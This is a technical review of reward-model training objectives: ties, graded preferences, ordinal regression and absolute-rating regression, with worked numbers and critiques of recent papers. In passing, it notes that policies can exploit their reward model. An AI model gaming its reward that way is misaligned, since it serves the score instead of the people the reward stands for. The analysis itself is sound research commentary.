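DPO trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs very large gaps in either direction. Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrank all the gaps, but the spread on tied pairs was still twice the average gap on clear pairs. With either tie model, the spread was less than half that average gap. The improvement in telling ties from real differences therefore came from the tie models, not just from a smaller overall scale.

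But Chen and colleagues didn't test an obvious baseline, which is to count each tie as half a win for each response. Marking one response in a near-tie as the winner is close to forcing an annotator to guess, and counting half-wins would remove that noise without a new model. Chen and colleagues also ran every experiment with a single random seed.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also used the Rao–Kupper model in DPO. They prompted Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B to judge whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's data were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, they built smaller datasets with increasing shares of ties and set ν to 5. The tie-aware policy's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie.

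That last result is little evidence of how well the tie model learns. DPO starts with π equal to π₀, where every gap is zero and the loss on a tied pair is already at its minimum. Tie-aware training on only ties should therefore leave the policy unchanged, so the comparison shows that the starting policy beats one trained on labels that a language model rated meaningless.

They also propose a correction for datasets without tie labels. It estimates the bias from splitting ties, subtracts it from the model's gap, and uses the result in the BT loss. As printed, the correction appears to have the wrong sign. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it makes the gap in the loss larger than the model's own, and the model learns a smaller gap than it would without the correction. With ν = 2 and a true gap of 1, ordinary BT training learns 0.90 and corrected training would learn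 0.80. Adding the bias, calculated from the model's own gap, would recover 1.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and at the optimum neither the bias nor the correction changes that for a single pair. The correction nevertheless raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model from 53.3% to 60.4% at ν = 5. The baseline was barely above chance after one pass over the data, so the gain may reflect faster training. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen.

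### Ties that people labelled

In an older test with human judgements, Tran and colleagues used search-engine data from a 2010 Yahoo! challenge, in which people graded 473,134 documents from 0 to 4 for relevance to a query. Two documents with the same grade count as tied. The researchers trained a linear scoring model with the BT loss, ignoring the tied pairs, and again with each of the tie models. They then measured how well the scores ranked documents for the 10% of queries they had held back. Both measures in the table are higher when a model puts relevant documents nearer the top.

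| Features and measure | BT, ties dropped | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, expected reciprocal rank | 0.4919 | 0.4941 | 0.4946 |
| Original features, top document (NDCG@1) | 0.6903 | 0.6944 | 0.6970 |
| Products of features, expected reciprocal rank | 0.5049 | 0.5013 | 0.5030 |
| Products of features, top document (NDCG@1) | 0.7183 | 0.7131 | 0.7136 |

Modelling ties helped slightly with the 519 original features and hurt slightly with about 14,000 products of those features. For ranking, these results give little reason to choose one of the three models over the others. They don't test the size of the gaps, where theory predicts a difference.

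The closest recent equivalent to a language reward model trained on human ties comes from video generation. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, choosing either video or a tie for each. They trained one 2-billion-parameter reward model with the Rao–Kupper loss (ν = 5) and another with the BT loss under the same settings. The BT model assigned large reward gaps to many tied pairs. The tie-aware model kept the gaps for most tied pairs near zero while still separating the clear pairs.

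The tie loss trains a model to do this, so doing so isn't evidence that the model ranks clear pairs any better. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that it gives more reliable feedback for reinforcement learning, but they warn that policies can still exploit their reward model. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a later video reward model with the same loss, ν and rationale.

People seem to use the tie option a lot when they have it. When Liu, Liu and colleagues measure accuracy with ties included, they count a pair as a tie if the gap between its two scores is below a cut-off, which they choose to maximise each model's accuracy. On the motion quality of videos, random scores reached 59.07%, and three earlier reward models reached between 59.03% and 59.05%. Calling every pair a tie would produce almost the same figures, so about 59% of the motion labels were probably ties. The language models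 in Liu, Ge and Zhu's experiment found ties in at most 2% of text pairs. Videos and text differ, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that language models can stand in for people who see no difference between two options.

A tie model also needs tie labels from annotators who compared the two responses and saw no difference. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators instead judged each video separately, for example on whether a human figure looked deformed. Two videos that both fail this test may fail it to very different degrees, but a tie model treats them as equal. Adding 150,000 such pairs and training with a tie-aware loss gave lower accuracy than training without them, and the video generator optimised against that reward model also scored worse on how realistic its people looked. The experiment changed both the data and the loss, so the pairs alone may have caused the worse results.

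### Benchmarks with several right answers

A reward model can also produce ties, and how a benchmark scores them affects the model's rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of video reward models, notes that published benchmarks usually leave out pairs on which the model ties. VisionReward, which tied on 21% of pairs, ranks second of nine models when ties are left out and seventh when they count as errors.

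Ordinary benchmarks also can't detect arbitrary preferences between equally good responses, because they contain only pairs with a winner. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added 102 prompts that each have several right answers. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, so it has seven. A reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the seven colours score between 2.0 and 2.5 and every wrong answer scores below 1.0, the model earns both kinds of credit.

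Reward models can do well on this set without training on ties. Malik and colleagues trained their own models with the ordinary BT loss. Their best 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.3 and their best 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.4, while the model that led the whole benchmark scored 81.2. Size and training data could explain these differences as easily as the objective could, and nobody in that comparison trained the same model with a tie-aware loss.

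Scores on the tie prompts are also only weakly related to downstream performance. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The average benchmark score correlated with performance at 0.87, but the score on the tie prompts correlated less strongly. They point out that none of those tests measures how a model treats equally good answers. Other researchers sometimes leave out the tie prompts, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), because they do not fit the evaluation method.

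Arbitrary gaps between the scores of right answers should do the most damage in reinforcement learning, and even a reward model that passes the test may cause it. This is because the test compares gaps only with one another, while their effect on a policy depends on the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05 in their own reinforcement learning runs. If "red" scores 2.5 and "green" scores 2.0, the best policy multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. The policy would almost never answer "green", although both answers are right and the reward model passed the test.

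## Using how strongly annotators prefer a response

A tie indicates that a reward gap is small. Annotators can also report how large a gap is by marking the chosen response as slightly better, better or much better. Plain Bradley–Terry (BT) training doesn't use these grades. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.313 whether the rejected response contained a clumsy sentence or a wrong answer.

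Developers often collect such grades but don't use them. For Llama 3, Meta kept only the pairs with the top two of four grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta also treated those two grades as equal.

### Margins and weights

Two small changes to the BT loss bring the strength of a preference back in. Let m be the annotator's grade: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Margin BT, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts the grade from the reward gap:

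loss = −log σ(d − m).

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, propose scaled BT, which multiplies the loss by the grade instead:

loss = −m log σ(d).

For a pair that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 1, the losses are:

| Annotator's grade | Plain BT | Margin BT | Scaled BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Better (m = 2) | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.627 |
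| Much better (m = 3) | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |

Margin BT gives this correct prediction a high loss of 2.127 because it subtracts the margin of 3 from the gap of 1, leaving −2. Plain BT gives the same loss to a model that scores the wrong response 2 points higher. Under margin BT, the gap has to reach 4 before the loss falls to 0.313.

When the preferred response scores 1 point higher, margin BT and scaled BT push the two scores apart almost equally hard, with slopes of magnitude 0.881 and 0.807. At a gap of 3, the slopes are 0.500 and 0.142, so margin BT keeps widening the gap while scaled BT has little effect. When the model orders a pair wrongly by 3 points, the slopes are 0.998 and 2.858. Compared with margin BT, scaled BT therefore puts more weight on serious mistakes and less on pairs that are already in the right order.

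Margin BT also requires developers to choose a number of reward points for each grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for Llama 2's four grades. The labels don't show that "significantly better" means 3 points. Scaled BT needs hand-picked numbers too, but they are weights, and giving a pair a weight of 3 is like including it three times in the data.

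When annotators disagree, this weighting can change which response wins. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. Plain BT puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Scaled BT gives A's supporters a total weight of 0.6 and B's a total of 1.2, so it puts B ahead by log 2, or 0.69. Labels that record only the winner can't produce this reversal. Whether it is an improvement depends on how consistently different people use "much better".

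### How HelpSteer2-Preference collected its grades

To compare these losses, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues published a dataset of graded preferences. Annotators chose one of six grades, three in favour of each response. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage neutral answers, but annotators could declare both responses invalid.

The guidelines tie each grade to a kind of difference between the responses. "Slightly better" covers small differences in clarity or formatting, and annotators should not use it if the responses differ in correctness or in how well they follow instructions. "Much better" applies if one answer is correct and the other isn't. If the responses are otherwise equal, annotators should mark the shorter one as slightly better.

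The vendor gave each task to three to five annotators. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each task, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks where those three grades spanned more than two points. They also excluded another 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which happens, for example, when two annotators slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training.

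Agreement between annotators was 0.489 for the raw grades and 0.878 after filtering, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Much of that rise comes from the filter itself, which removes conflicting grades, so the raw figure is a better guide to how reliably one person can grade a preference.

Excluding the zeros amounts to dropping ties, with the same loss of evidence about small reward gaps.

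Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BT | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin BT | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled BT | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Margin BT used the grades but did not raise the average score. Scaled BT raised it by 1.2 points, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to Scaled BT making the most effective use of preference strength. However, the table has only one score per loss, and plain BT is the best of the three on Reasoning. The 1.2-point gain is suggestive, but training noise can produce differences of about that size.

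### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories, replaces hand-picked margins with a model of how annotators choose a grade. As in the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator perceives the true gap d plus a logistic error. Thresholds cut the scale of perceived differences into intervals, one for each grade. The perceived difference exceeds a threshold t with probability σ(d − t), so

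P(grade between thresholds t₁ and t₂) = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂).

The loss is the negative log-probability of the grade the annotator gave. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model's weights, so the data determine how large a reward difference counts as "much better".

Take six grades with thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a true gap of 1 in favour of A. Annotators then choose these grades:

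| Grade | In favour of A | In favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 23.1% | 15.0% |
| Better | 23.1% | 7.2% |
| Much better | 26.9% | 4.7% |

The three grades in favour of A add up to 73.1%, which is σ(1). If developers kept only which response won, they would have ordinary Bradley–Terry data with the same gap. Bradley–Terry is the case with two grades and one threshold at zero. With three grades and thresholds at −α and α, the formula gives the Rao–Kupper probabilities, with the middle grade as the tie.

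Ordinal regression and plain BT therefore estimate the same rewards, but each graded label carries more information. With the thresholds above, assuming they are known, one graded label carries as much information as about 1.3 win-or-lose labels when the responses are equally good, 1.6 at a reward gap of 1, and 2.7 at a gap of 2. The advantage grows because when almost everyone picks the same winner, another vote for it adds little, but the grades still show how far ahead it is.

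### Grades as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues use the grades differently, as estimates of how many people would prefer the response. Their loss is

−Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d),

where d is now the score of the first response minus that of the second, and Z is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the grade. If "slightly better" means Z = 0.75, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of log 3, or 1.10. A tie with Z = 0.5 counts as half a win for each response, so this method extends the half-win treatment of ties to finer grades.

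The method assumes that the average of Z over annotators equals the share of the population who prefer the first response. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. To make the assumption more plausible, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

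Under this assumption, finer grades have the same expected loss as win-or-lose labels, so they lead to the same reward model when data is unlimited. When data is limited, finer grades help because they are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Win-or-lose labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. If 60% of annotators instead choose A and 40% declare a tie, which counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this result using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. A tie option doesn't guarantee less noise, since the variance would stay at 0.16 if annotators never used it.

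Their experiments compared reward models trained on win-or-lose labels, three grades, five grades and an "oracle" that supplied the exact preference probability. Models trained on finer grades were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on different data. No human annotator could supply exact probabilities, so the experiments show what grades can achieve under favourable conditions rather than how well people's grades work in practice.

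### What each loss does to the gap

If annotators choose grades by thresholds, the simpler losses produce gaps of the wrong size. This table shows the gap each loss would produce from unlimited labels on a single pair, using the same six grades with thresholds at 0, ±1 and ±2. The loss that treats grades as probabilities uses 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, which Afsharrad and colleagues give as example values.

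| True gap | Ordinal regression | Plain BT | Margin BT | Scaled BT | Grades as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 1.24 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.44 | 2.44 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.91 | 4.64 | 2.49 |

With every loss, the reward model scores the better response higher, which is enough for best-of-n sampling between two responses. In reinforcement learning, the developer could offset most of scaled BT's inflation of reward gaps by raising the KL penalty β. Margin BT is harder to correct because it multiplies a gap of 1 by 2.7 but a gap of 4 by only 1.7. Treating grades as probabilities compresses large gaps, and with these values the learned gap cannot exceed log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. That limit also keeps the gap finite when annotators are unanimous.

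But thresholds are an assumption too. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how often annotators agree, which isn't the same as how strongly they prefer a response. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators who see two otherwise equal answers should all choose the shorter one and mark it slightly better. Plain BT would infer an enormous gap from that unanimity, and assigning a probability of 0.75 would understate the agreement. Ordinal regression would at least keep the gap small, but it can't describe this pair either. With the thresholds above, it predicts that at most 24% of annotators would choose "slightly better" for a given response, because it assumes the same amount of error on every pair.

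### The March 2026 test of learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression to reward models and criticise margin BT, scaled BT and probability labels for not modelling how people choose grades. They use seven grades, from −3 to 3 with zero as a tie, separated by six thresholds. They fit all six separately in the asymmetric version, while in the symmetric version the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A.

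A good argument for the symmetric version is that the order in which annotators see the two responses is usually arbitrary, so swapping them should only reverse the sign of the grade. HelpSteer2's annotators favoured the second response, by 41.6% to 36.5%, but Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If so, using asymmetric thresholds would wrongly attribute a real difference in quality to annotators' bias toward the second response.

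Learned thresholds bring back the problem of infinite scores. If every training gap falls in the right interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squared thresholds. Contrary to their claim, the penalty doesn't ensure a finite optimum for pairs marked "much better", because that grade has no upper threshold and its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In the training runs they plot, the rewards nevertheless settled at moderate values.

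They also test an "all-threshold" loss, which drops the probability model and adds a separate penalty for each threshold where the gap falls on the wrong side. As printed, the formula assigns the same target interval to a tie as to a "slightly better" rating for the first response. This may be only a notation error, but if the code has it too, it would put the loss at a disadvantage.

The experiments used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) and two sets of human grades, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. Afsharrad and colleagues tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which includes subtle errors and differences of style. The table averages their results over the six combinations of base model and training data.

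| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Scaled BT | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin BT | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Grades as probabilities | 73.8 | 59.9 |

Symmetric ordinal regression has the highest average on both benchmarks, but it leads the best simpler loss by only 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. It ranks first in seven of the twelve individual comparisons. With Zephyr and HelpSteer2, it ties for last on RewardBench.

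All the runs used the same random seed, so the main results don't measure training noise, but the tests with corrupted labels give a rough estimate of it. Afsharrad and colleagues moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one step at random and retrained the symmetric Llama model. Its RewardBench average was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with 75% of the labels shifted, and 84.6 with all of them shifted. Corrupting the last quarter of the labels can hardly have improved the model by 3.8 points, so differences of this size can arise by chance. They are larger than the method's average lead.

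Afsharrad and colleagues conclude from these tests that the learned thresholds absorb systematic errors. A simpler explanation is that a one-step shift never reverses a preference. It can only turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better". Random grades do reverse some preferences, and they lowered the average to 80.4 when they replaced 25% of labels, to 75.7 at 50% and to 53.2 at 100%. Afsharrad and colleagues ran these tests only on their own method, so the results don't show whether plain BT would have done just as well.

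Plain BT appears in only one comparison, which covers pairs the model orders wrongly. On RewardBench, the plain BT model made 433 errors with an average gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction, and the ordinal model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.50. The drop in the number of errors is a real improvement, but the 87% drop in their size may not be. Under the BT loss, the overall size of the scores depends partly on when training stops, while the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small. Dividing the size of each model's errors by its typical gap would make the comparison fair.

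Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to test whether developers could get the same benefit by training a simpler reward model and fitting the thresholds afterwards. On test pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the grade to within one step 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the simpler models. The simpler models are a weak baseline. About 55% of all HelpSteer2 pairs have an averaged grade of −1, 0 or 1, according to figures from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, so always answering "no preference" would do better. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models, where the gaps between reward scores tend to be wider than on new pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would avoid this.

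### Grades in the output instead of the labels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a paper from February 2026, puts the ordered grades in the reward model's output instead of the labels, so annotators only have to pick the better response. The method prompts the language model to rate a response from 1 to 9 and reads the probability of each digit as the next token. It then rescales these nine probabilities into a distribution over ratings and uses the average rating as the reward.

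If p_c is the distribution for the chosen response and p_r the one for the rejected response, the model's probability that the chosen response wins is

P = Σ p_c(i) p_r(j), summed over all ratings i > j,

and the loss is −log P. Suppose there were only three ratings, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the rejected one. The chosen response wins with a rating of 2 against 1, or a rating of 3 against 1 or 2, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. The average ratings are 2.3 and 1.7. Since every rating lies between 1 and 9, the reward gap can't exceed 8, even on unanimous pairs.

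The paper presents the spread of the ratings as a measure of uncertainty, but choices between pairs don't determine that spread. Suppose annotators choose A and B equally often. The loss is lowest when each wins with probability one half and their ratings are never equal. A model can achieve this by always rating A at 5 and rating B at 1 half the time and 9 the other half. B then looks highly controversial, although the only evidence is that annotators chose it half the time. If the model spread its ratings for both responses evenly from 1 to 9, each would win with probability 0.44, and the loss would be higher.

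The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 preference pairs from two public datasets. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models. The earlier models had different training data and base models, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of the loss. In a closer comparison, replacing the ordinal loss with the BT loss in the 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. But the ordinal method reuses the language model's ability to produce digits, while standard BT models add a new output layer, so the architecture may explain part of the drop. For scale, the 72-billion-parameter ordinal model averaged 1.1 points less than the 32-billion-parameter one.

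An optional stage uses richer labels. Each response is labelled good, normal or bad, and training moves its ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. GPT-4o labelled the general data, with some manual correction on tasks such as mathematics and coding. These labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of verifiably correct answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The researchers suspect noise in the AI labels.

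### Separating the loss from the labels

An improvement over plain BT could come from a better likelihood or from more informative labels. Afsharrad and colleagues' main results can't separate the two, because every method in them uses the grades. The results do show that the choice of loss matters when the labels are the same, though the methods may still learn from different numbers of pairs. HelpSteer2 has 8,677 training pairs, including those with an average grade of zero, and ordinal regression can learn from all of them. Scaled BT gives the zero-grade pairs no weight, which leaves about 6,766.

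The February 2026 paper includes a better test, on conversations in which a language model plays a character. Six human experts labelled the responses good, normal or bad, and a label counted only if at least two experts agreed. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models with and without these labels. The paper calls the baseline that uses the labels "BT with margin", but its formula is scaled BT, with weights of 1, 3 or 10 depending on how far apart the two labels are. Each score is the average of four measures of accuracy.

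| Training data | Plain BT | Ordinal output | Scaled BT with quality labels | Ordinal output with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play only | 63.5 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| Role play and general data | 66.3 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 70.2 |

Switching from BT to the ordinal output adds 0.8 to 2.3 points when the labels stay the same. Using the quality labels adds 0.7 to 2.1 points when the kind of model stays the same. The two effects are about equal, and scaled BT with the quality labels nearly matches the ordinal model without them.

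Three of the four measures check whether the highest- or lowest-scored response is good or bad by the same standard as the quality labels, which favours the labels. On the fourth, which counts correctly ordered pairs, the labels add 0.6 to 1.5 points and the ordinal output adds 0.5 to 1.1. These effects are small and come from single scores, but they suggest that developers who already have graded preferences can get much of the benefit by changing one line of the BT loss.

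Developers who don't have grades yet could instead spend the money on more comparisons. In the threshold example, a graded label was worth between 1.3 and 2.7 ordinary ones. If grading takes an annotator twice as long as picking a winner, the developer would learn more from a grade on pairs with a clear favourite, but more from a second person's pick on close pairs.

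## Predicting absolute ratings by regression

Unlike a graded preference, which compares two responses, an absolute rating describes a single response, such as its helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. A regression reward model learns to predict that number, so it needs no second response and no link function. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* points out that ArmoRM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which both led RewardBench for a time, are regression models.

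### Squared error and the average rating

The architecture hardly changes. A linear layer turns the last token's hidden state into a score s, and training minimises

loss = (s − y)²,

where y is the rating. If the model predicts 2.5 and the rating is 4, the loss is 2.25. When several people rate the same response, the average loss is

(s − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings.

The variance of the ratings doesn't depend on s, so the best prediction is the mean rating. If every rater gives a response a 4, the best score is 4, whereas the BT loss on a pair where every rater prefers the same response has no finite optimum.

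The slope of the loss is 2(s − y), which grows with the error. A careless 0 on a response that the model scores 4 has eight times the effect of a rating that is half a point off. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. To limit the effect of such errors, it drops outlying ratings before averaging, as it does with preference grades.

HelpSteer2's annotators rate five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model can predict all five with five outputs, adding up the squared errors, but developers then need weights to combine the predictions into one reward:

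r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried every combination of weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, about 4 million in total. The weights can't be derived from the ratings, because the ratings don't measure how much correctness is worth relative to brevity.

### What a fixed scale adds

Adding 10 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but makes a regression model's predictions wrong. Squared error fixes both the zero point and the scale of the scores, so a score means the same thing as the rating it predicts. In HelpSteer2, a rating of 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful.

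This lets a developer judge a response without comparing it to another. A developer collecting examples for fine-tuning can keep every response with a predicted rating of at least 3. If all ten responses to a prompt are poor, the filter discards all ten, while a Bradley–Terry model can only identify the least poor. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best preference-trained model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better in its pair as the worse. They recommend regression models for filtering data, and note that predictions for separate attributes also help to explain a score, for instance by showing that a response is long but simple.

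The claim that the regression scores are well calibrated is based on their usually falling between 0 and 4. This is a weak test, since a model that gave every response a 2 would pass it. A better test would collect responses with predicted ratings near 3 and check whether new annotators rate them 3 on average.

When two excellent responses both get the maximum rating, squared error trains the model to score them equally, even if everyone prefers the same one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and a large share of responses got the maximum. Alpaca-7B is weak by current standards, so the problem should be worse with better policies. This matters for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which both depend on telling the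 best responses apart.

Bansal and colleagues map the ratings to between 0 and 1 and pass the model's score through a sigmoid before taking the squared error. The sigmoid keeps predictions in that range, but if every rater gives a response the maximum rating, its score again has no finite optimum.

### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose two people rate two responses.

| Rater | A | B |
|---|---|---|
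| Strict | 2 | 1 |
| Lenient | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater both prefer response A to response B. If the strict rater sees only A and gives it a 2, and the lenient rater sees only B and gives it a 3, regression ranks B first. Asking either rater to choose between the two responses would have kept the right order.

When developers assign each response to one of the two raters at random, this reversal happens a quarter of the time. It adds noise, but with enough data the model still learns that responses like A average 3 and responses like B average 2. Assigning raters by subject creates a bias that more data from the same raters won't correct. For example, if the strict rater handles all the programming questions, the model learns that answers about programming are worse.

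The HelpSteer2 annotators saw both responses to a prompt, rated each one, and then chose between them. A lenient rater raises both ratings equally, so the leniency cancels when the two responses are compared. It doesn't cancel when a filter applies one fixed threshold to responses to different prompts. Differences between raters therefore do the most damage to comparisons across prompts, which are the main advantage of absolute ratings.

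Developers can correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings, and for a habit of using the extremes by dividing by each rater's standard deviation. Both corrections assume that the raters saw responses of similar quality. Otherwise a fair rater who got a bad batch looks strict, and the correction raises the ratings of bad responses.

### When ratings and choices disagree

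Even when raters are careful and use the scale in the same way, most of them can prefer the response with the lower average rating. Suppose response A explains a medical result in technical language and response B explains it in plain words. The 60% of raters who know the vocabulary rate A 4 and B 3. The other 40% can't follow A at all, so they rate A 0 and B 4. Most raters prefer A, but its average rating is 2.4 and B's is 3.4.

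If people choose between the two, A wins by 60 to 40, and the BT loss is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher. The mean ratings are

A: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4,

so regression puts B ahead by a full point. Best-of-n sampling would deliver A with one reward model and B with the other. Under a KL penalty with β = 1 and two equally likely responses, the policy would produce A 60% of the time with the first and 27% with the second.

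A is better if "better" means that more people would choose it, and B is better if it means a higher average rating. More labels can't settle which is better, because each model has already learned its own target correctly. A developer who chooses an objective is therefore also choosing between these definitions.

The average is appealing here because a useless answer is much worse for the 40% than slightly plain language is for the 60%. But averaging assumes that one person's four-point difference matters four times as much as another person's one-point difference, which the data don't establish. The 40% may simply tend to give extreme ratings. If a developer standardised each rater's scores using only these two responses, every rater would give +1 to one and −1 to the other. The averages would be 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, which again reflects only the majority vote. Standardising over many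 responses keeps some of the difference in strength, but gives each rater about the same total influence.

Averaging also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the 60% knew how developers used their ratings, they could give B a 0 instead of a 3. B's mean would fall to 1.6, and A would win. Raters can't exaggerate when they only choose between two responses, because each choice counts equally.

Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and choices independently for the same 500 pairs and found that the order implied by people's ratings disagreed with their choices on 58% of pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they used as a second annotator, disagreed with itself in this way on 59.4%. These figures overstate the number of reversals, because two equal ratings count as a disagreement whenever the annotator chose a winner. People also disagree when they answer the same question. A fourth annotator matched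 the majority choice of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side declared a tie. Still, in the cases Bansal and colleagues examined, people gave higher ratings to responses that packed in more information, but preferred accuracy when they compared two responses side by side.

They then trained a regression model and a Bradley–Terry model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels and used each for best-of-n sampling. When people chose between responses, the Bradley–Terry policy's win rate was 11.2 points above the original model's, and the regression policy's was 5.3 points above. When people rated the responses instead, regression gained 5 points and Bradley–Terry gained 4. Each method did better on the test that matched its training labels, although regression's one-point lead is tiny. The Bradley–Terry model also had a larger budget, with 46,500 comparisons that cost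 $600, against 24,600 ratings that cost $150.

### Bradley–Terry as a vote count

With more than two responses, the Bradley–Terry objective doesn't always follow the majority either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people differ in ways the labels don't record, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses the average probability that a response is preferred to each of the others. This follows from the same fact that links Bradley–Terry scores to win rates when every pair is equally common.

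If the example includes a third response C, a vague answer that everyone rates 1, the people who rate A 4 and B 3 put C last. The others rank B first, C second and A last. B therefore beats C every time, while A beats both B and C 60% of the time.

| Response | Mean rating | Borda count | BT score, with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 3.4 | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 1.0 | 20% | −1.24 |

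The Bradley–Terry model now ranks B first, as the ratings do, although 60% of people still choose A over B. The labels contain no ratings, but the comparisons with C give a rough measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to another. For 40% of people, A is so bad that they choose even C, a vague answer, over it.

The Borda count is an unreliable measure because it depends on which other responses the dataset contains. If everyone placed C between A and B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A and 40% for B, and A would win. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. With the original C, A comes first whenever comparisons of A with B are more than twice as common as comparisons of either with C. A mean rating doesn't depend on the other responses unless their presence changes how people use the scale.

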